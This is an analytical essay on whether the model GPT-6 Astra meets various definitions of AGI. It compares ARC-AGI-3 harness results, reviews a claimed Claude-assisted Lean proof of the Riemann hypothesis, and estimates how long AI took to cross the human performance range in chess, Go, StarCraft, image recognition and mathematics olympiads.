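Gary Marcus quickly objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed to ten tasks he had proposed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who joined him in counting success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark supplied Astra's most striking result, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant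 marketing term", though he thought it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age.

### Strong and weak results

Most of the published scores come from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result at any setting. These are some of the highest and lowest, with the best score by another model in the same tables:

| Test | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
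| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | 100% | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96.0% | 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks (using a computer, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
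| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GeneBench Pro (science) | 37.1% | 32.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Astra's profile looks uneven, but the tables contain no human scores, so it is hard to tell how Astra compares with people. Its 37.1% on GeneBench Pro could be worse than a typical biologist's result or much better. Judging Astra by a definition with a human baseline requires that comparison.

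The two ExploitBench results are a reason to be careful with the perfect scores as well. OpenAI ran the newer test partly because the older flaws might have been in models' training data. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39.0%.

Astra's contribution to number theory is harder to attribute to memorization. For more than a decade, the best result showed that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. The word "helped" does not specify how much of the work mathematicians did.

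Astra trails three Claude models on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. OpenAI reports a score of 61.2 for Astra and scores between 62.1 and 65.7 for the Claude models. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its all-round ability should probably call those three AGIs too.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The scores it gives match those from OpenAI and ARC Prize, but it omits some of the conditions. For example, it reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but not that this happened only in the more favourable of two harnesses. It also attributes Brockman's "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript doesn't contain the quote.

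For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, the AGI Society lists "prior GPT evidence" and no result for Astra. Yet elsewhere it rightly warns that what several systems can do together isn't necessarily what Astra can do, and the same caution applies to evidence from earlier models. The warning came just after OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

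### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize tested Astra on its unfamiliar games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra received everything it needed to solve a game and could carry forward any notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the earlier conversation grew too long, a summary replaced it.

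In July, OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

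Astra's results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, show the same effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. More effort generally raises the score in the Standard harness, apart from a dip at "low", but makes almost no difference in the other harness. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to rediscover the rules on every move needs far more reasoning.

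The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is about half right. The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses, and OpenAI's launch table prints those numbers side by side. But in the Standard harness alone, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. Even when Sol was allowed to keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the adapter wouldn't get just any model to that score.

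### Whether memory belongs to the system

If a chess player forgot her thoughts after every move, except for what she had written on a card, her results would depend on her note-taking as well as her chess. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 kept their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison. Google DeepMind's researchers would also test the whole system. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memories are stored in a model's weights or in a scratchpad is a detail.

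ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, which is reasonable because shared conditions make a ranking fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that harness. This is less convincing, since many people would also fail if they lost their train of thought after every move. The adapter does have a real drawback, because testers can't see the stored reasoning.

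The choice of harness may matter less than the people arguing about it think. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, apparently on the public games. If so, Astra beat the average tester even in the Standard harness, and on harder games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but one is plausible because the official baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level.

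With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be $171 a game even if it covered all 110 private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Neither harness tests whether Astra remembers anything after the game ends. Several definitions depend on this different kind of memory.

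### The definitions in turn

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | generality, at almost any depth | Met | they thought the language models of 2023 met it |
| Google DeepMind's levels: Emerging AGI | at least the level of an unskilled person | Met | ChatGPT was already there in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's levels: Competent AGI | the median skilled adult, on most tasks | Not tested | the launch results hardly compare Astra with skilled adults |
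| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | above the median adult in every faculty | Not tested | neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports results by faculty |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% on ten abilities | Not tested; probably not met | long-term memory |
| OpenAI's charter | better than people at most economically valuable work | Not tested | samples of desk work, without human scores |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | success across all computable environments | Not tested | nobody can compute the score, and no score marks human level |
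| ARC Prize's definition | any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it | Not tested beyond games | human parity on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | eight of ten | Not met | no sign of successes at eight |
| Huang's definition of March | create a $1 billion company | Not met | no such company yet |

Astra would probably reach Competent AGI if "most tasks" meant a bare majority, since it is far better at mathematics and coding than the median person with those skills. This is a guess, because nobody has listed the tasks. If the required share were about 90%, the result would depend on Astra's weaker subjects, and the launch results are too limited to show whether it qualifies.

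The definition based on ten abilities is the most likely to give a clear verdict. If Astra scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total can't exceed 90%, however well it does in mathematics.

In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can now keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it saw earlier. If testers accepted such notes and Astra earned about six points with them, its ceiling would rise to 96%, which is still below 100% but just above the 95% mark that Adam Khoja uses in his forecasts.

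The launch tables omit GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, which would have been useful here because it compares models with experienced workers. AutomationBench is a poor substitute. Astra's score of 41.4% on it suggests that the model still needs supervision for a lot of professional work, though people might also fail many of those tasks.

OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web attributes this definition to OpenAI's charter, but the charter's definition is the one about work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the AI must be smarter than, and at what. Without answers, no result could show whether an AI meets the definition.

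Astra has advanced most in learning efficiency. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI in the games of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but they no longer need fewer than Astra. However, each game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Work and ordinary life are usually less clearly defined, and ARC Prize concedes that its benchmark doesn't capture that.

### The case that AGI had arrived

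The argument from generality begins with language. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. People who lose language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics and play chess, but he argues that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model, so users can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. It can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

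Google DeepMind replied in 2023 that the models were too unreliable for their generality to count. That argument is now much weaker, because a model that helps improve a theorem about primes, works inside ordinary software and learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people has depth as well as breadth.

Some of the tests that Astra hasn't passed are also hard for humans. One of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg lists this among the things a well-educated adult can do, but very few can. Forrester, a research and advisory company, objects, with some justification, that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

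Forrester's own case for AGI is weaker. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, before it could know the results, and judges that Astra meets the first of its four stages, "competent AGI". But that stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means. Forrester also writes as if Astra had built its own software libraries during the 62.7% run. ARC Prize observed this behavior in a third harness, where Astra could run code and its results were no longer comparable with people's.

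### The case that it had not

If an AGI must match people in every ability, including mundane ones, one clear failure is enough to rule Astra out. The most likely failure is memory. Even Forrester accepts that what Astra learns "dies with the run". A person who mastered a dozen new games in a day and remembered none of them the next morning would have a serious disability, and no employer would expect them to learn a job over time.

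There are probably other gaps. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is only a prediction, but it is easy to check, and the record of earlier models supports it.

Ben Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a machine that did everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would satisfy nearly every definition in the table. The lack of a creative spark is a real objection, though it is hard to test.

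Supervision is another weak point. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had GPT-5.6 move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". One errand with an older model proves little about Astra, which OpenAI trained heavily for such work, but it does show that a model can finish a task and still be far from "highly autonomous".

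Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. He thinks these should rise by about one percentage point if investors expect AI to raise economic growth by that much. They hardly changed when Astra was released. A study by two MIT economists, which Halperin mentioned to Roytburg, found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors apparently don't expect Astra to transform the economy soon. They could be wrong, and slow adoption would delay Astra's economic effects in any case.

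## The claimed Riemann proof and the uneven profile of AI

On 20 November 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Several groups have since checked the proof by computer and found no errors, though nobody fully understands it yet. Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still can't drive as well as a teenager.

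An AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be bad at things that most people find easy. If AGI requires every human ability, the first AGI will already be superhuman in many of them because AI abilities are uneven, and the human-level stage may be brief or may never occur.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. This would mean that the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million.

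Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. However, finding repeated zeros takes calculus, and one can't differentiate a whole number.

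Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this step with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as √X for a weighted count of primes up to X. For primes up to a million, the chain has 1,000 transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

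The proof is therefore a joint result. Torres (2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a related result. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from his guidance.

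### Who checked the proof

Alpöge released the claimed proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and did not publish a written version. He claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure as fact in December.

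Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

| What could be wrong | What the communities found |
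|---|---|
| The formal statement might not be the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| The code might not compile | dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code might prove something else | two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Lean might have accepted a false proof | several checkers in different programming languages accepted it too |

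Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, which itself relies on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Two mathematicians also ran their own checks: Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumptions were added. Rubinstein's checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis, about a family of functions related to the zeta function, while the communities' statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself.

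Both men used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run these checks, but Lean's kernel and independently written versions of it decided whether the proof was valid, not Claude. The kernel is a small program that applies fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

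On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, made with Claude's help. The more compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Techno-Science reports that Rubinstein finished checking it a day later and found no errors. The proof is very probably correct, since several separately written checkers would all have had to miss an error.

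Understanding the claimed proof will take longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but its 22 November draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts an "arduous" journey to rigorous human understanding. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

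The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, doesn't think the proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest "in the name of mountaineering". Her objection is to the method, which does matter in mountaineering. But most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a proof produced this way could still count as evidence of capability.

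### Musk, LeCun and the teenage driver

Musk wrote that the proof showed superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV (2026). By the usual definitions, he was wrong, because the Riemann hypothesis belongs to only one field and Claude had an expert to guide it.

LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". There is still no level-5 self-driving car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, whereas developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

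NDTV quotes one reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, but those years include only about 100,000 waking hours, and even one billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Another reply is that self-driving cars already drive better than people and carry paying passengers. This is a better objection, because a car can be superhuman on the roads it serves without reaching level 5. LeCun's standard for driving is all-or-nothing, and many human drivers would also struggle in an unfamiliar country or a blizzard.

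A more general defence of Musk's position is that the remaining gaps are not gaps in intelligence. A physicist who becomes paralysed can no longer load a dishwasher, but nobody would call her less intelligent. If robots fall short because their hands are clumsy or their batteries run down, that might not make the AI that controls them less intelligent either.

This defence works quite well for hands and much less well for driving. A car already has everything it needs to turn, accelerate and brake, so it mostly lacks the cognitive abilities to understand what is happening on the road and decide what to do. The defence also doesn't help with GPT-5's lack of long-term memory, which has nothing to do with bodies.

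LeCun's examples also weaken claims of AGI less than claims of superintelligence, since several definitions of AGI leave out physical work. His point about practice time is a stronger objection, because slow learning on any task would count against a system under Chollet's definition.

LeCun has long objected to the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised, not general. Chollet says much the same about human intelligence. This view is a good reason to distrust any definition that treats "human-level" and "general" as synonyms, but it fits poorly with LeCun's reply to Musk. If people are specialists, driving and tidying a room may be among their specialities, and a machine that is bad at them could be a different kind of specialist. The comparison with an eight-year-old matters only if we want machines to do what people do, which most definitions of AGI assume.

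### Why the first AGI may already be superhuman

Few people expected AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unproven until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the proof, once said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, because mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems", a remark that Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) repeats from Scientific American. So far, a machine's ability to do something this hard doesn't seem to mean that it can do nearly everything else, although that seems a natural assumption.

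If AI reaches human level in different abilities at different times, it won't meet a strict definition of AGI until the slowest one gets there. The others will keep improving in the meantime. By the time the slowest matches an ordinary person, many of the others may have passed the best person alive, and little would separate the first AGI from superintelligence.

Suppose there are only five abilities, and AI reaches human level in them in these years:

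| Ability | Level with the median human | Level with the best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| B | 2022 | 2026 | 4 |
| C | 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| D | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| E | 2032 | 2034 | 2 |

The dates are invented. For simplicity, superintelligence here means matching the best human in all five abilities, which happens in 2034. If AGI means reaching the median in a majority of abilities, it arrives in 2024, when ability C reaches the median, and the human-level stage lasts ten years. If AGI means reaching the median in all five, it arrives in 2032 and the stage lasts two years. By 2032, AI already matches or surpasses the best human in four of the five abilities.

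In 2026, AI is at least as good as the best human in abilities A, B and C, and worse than the median human in D and E. It isn't between the median and the best human in any ability, even though under the majority definition the human-level stage would have begun two years earlier.

The definition of superintelligence matters as much as the definition of AGI:

| AGI: median human in | Superintelligence: best human in | Stage | Length |
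|---|---|---|---|
| three abilities | all five | 2024 to 2034 | 10 years |
| all five | all five | 2032 to 2034 | 2 years |
| three | three | 2024 to 2026 | 2 years |
| all five | four | both in 2032 | none |
| all five | three | superintelligence in 2026, AGI in 2032 | none |

The fourth row is the most realistic of the stricter ones, because definitions of superintelligence usually require surpassing people in "virtually all" domains, while several definitions of AGI allow no exceptions. The stage lasts ten years in the first row because that row combines a lenient definition of AGI with a strict definition of superintelligence.

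When both definitions require all five abilities, the stage ends when the last ability reaches the level of the best human. In the example, that ability is E. The stage can't start until E has reached the median, so it can't last longer than E takes to get from the median to the best human, however long the other abilities took. The human range in that one ability matters much more than the average human range.

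### Where the argument is weak

The last ability may take a long time to cross the human range. If E reached the level of the best human in 2052 instead of 2034, the strict stage would last 20 years, and AI would be superhuman at nearly everything else throughout. The first AGI would still be superhuman in many abilities, as the argument claims, but the stage would not be short, as it also claims.

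The human-level stage may end slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the abilities that AI acquires last will tend to be the ones that are hard to test. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but nobody can write one that reliably checks whether a manager handled a quarrel between two employees well. Whatever made AI slow to reach the median in such an ability could also keep it from improving much afterwards. It would be hard to tell when AI had passed the best human, so people might argue for years about whether the stage had ended.

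However, an AI that is superhuman at research might find better ways to train the missing abilities, which would shorten the human-level stage. The later the last ability arrived, the more of this help would be available.

The timing and length of the stage also depend on which abilities we count. If we leave out E because it is a physical skill such as driving, AGI in the remaining abilities arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032. The stage then lasts five years instead of two, and it ends by the time it would otherwise have begun. Leaving out the slowest ability never delays strict AGI, but it can make the stage longer or shorter. If D had reached the level of the best human in 2028, leaving out E would have shortened the stage to one year.

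A more basic problem is that the start of a strict human-level stage might not matter much. In the example, an AI with abilities A to D at or above the median from 2027 isn't an AGI until 2032, but it might transform scientific research in those five years if research doesn't depend on E. Claude did not need to drive or run a household to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly write that AI able to do all AI research could arrive before AGI.

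Yudkowsky worries about this kind of system. He notes that "make AI better at making AI" is also testable, and compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it might soon produce some that is.

The comparison goes further than the evidence. Checking a proof in Lean takes little compute and gives a definite answer, whereas testing an idea for a better AI model can mean training the model, which takes a lot of it, and the results are often ambiguous. Claude also had months of guidance from somebody who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. The proof is good evidence that AI can contribute ideas at the frontier of a field where answers can be checked, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research programme by itself.

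### Dividing the stage into phases

If AI passes people in one ability after another, a single date for AGI leaves out most of what happens. Several writers have therefore divided the human-level stage into phases, though in different ways.

Google DeepMind's levels divide it by depth, into Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI. This works well if all abilities improve together. If they improve unevenly and every ability must reach a level, the levels would describe only the weakest ability. In the example, AI would move through the levels between 2032 and 2034 entirely because of its progress in E.

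Legg's division into minimal and full AGI has a similar problem. If AI's abilities are very uneven, it will manage some of the exceptional achievements that full AGI requires before it can do everything that most people typically do. Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis is clearly such an achievement, and it came while people were still finding ordinary tasks that AI couldn't do. Legg expects three to six years between minimal and full AGI. AI might spend most of that time gaining the remaining exceptional abilities, or there might be very few left to gain by then.

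One could also count how many abilities have passed each bar:

| Year | Abilities at or above the median human | Abilities at or above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| 2027 | 4 | 3 |
| 2032 | 5 | 4 |
| 2034 | 5 | 5 |

These counts show progress that a single level would hide, such as the two abilities that reach the level of the best human in 2026. Like the AGI score, they depend on how the abilities are divided and weighted.

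The commenter who preferred to call takeoffs long or short would divide the period by AI's effect on research, from tripling a laboratory's research labour to making the best human scientists obsolete. Neither milestone requires every human ability, so a system could reach both without being able to drive or remember the previous week. These phases are therefore more useful for predicting how soon superintelligence might follow, but they can't be used to determine when AI has matched people at everything.

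## How long AI took to cross the human range in chess, Go and other fields

If AGI requires every ability, the human-level stage can last no longer than the final ability takes to cross the human range. Nobody can time that crossing yet, but AI has crossed all or most of the range in several individual fields, taking about 49 years in chess and three years in a test of image recognition.

### The village idiot and Einstein

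Yudkowsky argued that the human range is narrow in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and reserved the rest for greater minds. He called the distance between the idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs" because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

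The essay is about how minds are built and gives no dates. Bostrom applied the idea to time in a 2015 TED talk, which the Cambridge research centre CSER quotes. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot. It would then pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

The second claim follows from the first only if minds with similar designs are about equally hard to build. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that assumption. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations arise in every human generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the best brains were extremely hard.

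AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that the range looks wide when measured by what people achieve. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need, even though their bodies are nearly identical. AI Impacts concedes that such differences are weak evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI. The history of AI is better evidence because it shows how long the improvement took.

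### Five crossings

For each field, AI Impacts looked for the year a program first performed like a human beginner and the year one first matched the best humans, then counted the years between them.

| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | beginner, about 1956 and by 1961 at the latest | level with the champion, 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
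| Go | beginner, before 1987 | best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Image recognition | median of five volunteers, 2012 | one trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data, because players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one that the opponent scores. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating on record in 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures 49 years, from a program rated about 800 in 1957 to Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 in 2006. The source of the 1957 figure seems to be unknown. Ending at Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov would give 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player.

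The end date for Go also requires some inference. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and that in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the end of the crossing at a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without beating Tinsley in that match, so the result shows little more than that the program was level with him.

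AI hadn't fully crossed the human range in the strategy video game StarCraft by the end date in the table. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts about 21 years up to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had come 13th in that year's world championship circuit. AlphaStar later placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers, or roughly the top 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Many observers complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could, which Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers mostly correct. AlphaStar also played the sequel to the StarCraft game that the programs of 1998 played.

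Image recognition has the shortest crossing time and the weakest human baselines. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, out of 1,000 categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five staff and friends, whose median error rate was 19%. The upper level came from a single trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1%, which a program beat in 2015 with 4.5%.

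Many of the categories are breeds of dog and other things that most people can recognise but not name exactly. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson describes a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and scored objects separately from living things. On one group, apparently the objects, the median person got 99% right and the best AI 95%. AI may therefore have crossed the human range in three years mostly by learning names, which computers are good at.

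### How the starting point changes the answer

"Beginner" is a low and rather vague starting point, and choosing a higher one can make the crossing much shorter. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

| Field | Level at the start | Years to the top |
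|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, rated 800 | 49 |
| Chess | rated 1300 | about 40 |
| Chess, home computers only | rated 1631 | 21 |
| Go | beginner | over 30 |
| Go | first win against a professional | about half a year |
| Image recognition | median of the five volunteers | 3 |
| Image recognition | best of the five volunteers | 1 or 2 |

The 21-year figure for home computers comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which follows a Swedish rating list from 1984, when the top program had 1631 points, to 2005, when a program passed the best humans. Larger computers had probably reached 1631 points before 1984, so part of the difference between 40 years and 21 comes from the choice of computer.

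An average chess player is rated about 1500, but most adults hardly play and would do much worse. The median skilled adult in Google DeepMind's 2023 levels would therefore be rated around 1500, while the median adult in a sample of the general population would be closer to a beginner. Using the first baseline instead of the second could shorten the measured time AI took to cross the human range in chess by a decade or more.

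Under any of these choices, the chess programs' rate of improvement changed little at human level. They gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Human and machine ratings come from different lists and may not be exactly comparable, but the programs clearly didn't start improving much faster once they had caught up with people. They took nearly half a century to cross the human range in chess because it is about 2,000 points wide.

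### Mathematics, medicine and other recent cases

AI has crossed the top of the human range much faster in competition mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest of six problems, worth 42 points in all, for people under 20.

| Year | Best AI results | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google: four of six problems, silver standard | had hours, where Google's system took two to three days |
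| 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 35 points, gold standard | five scored 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu: 42 points | seven of 666 scored 42 |

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives the 2025 scores, and *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the other two years. The organisers didn't confirm all of these results. In 2025 they confirmed Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers. In 2026, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. *Premieră mondială* (Jurnalul, 2026) reports that the organisers graded Huawei's solutions too. It also reports that four more perfect scores, by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, came from an investor's own test, which AI agents marked.

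The olympiad can't show when AI entered the human range, because most adults would score zero, as would a system with no mathematical ability. The mathematics part of the AGI score gives a rough starting point. GPT-4, released in March 2023, earned four of the ten points that a well-educated adult should get. AI therefore took less than three and a half years to go from below that adult's level to the level of the best young contestants. The best research mathematicians are better still, and AI may now be close to their level in some areas, given Claude's part in the claimed Riemann proof.

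Models crossed the range on ARC-AGI-3's games even faster, in about six months, if one accepts the harness that preserves their reasoning.

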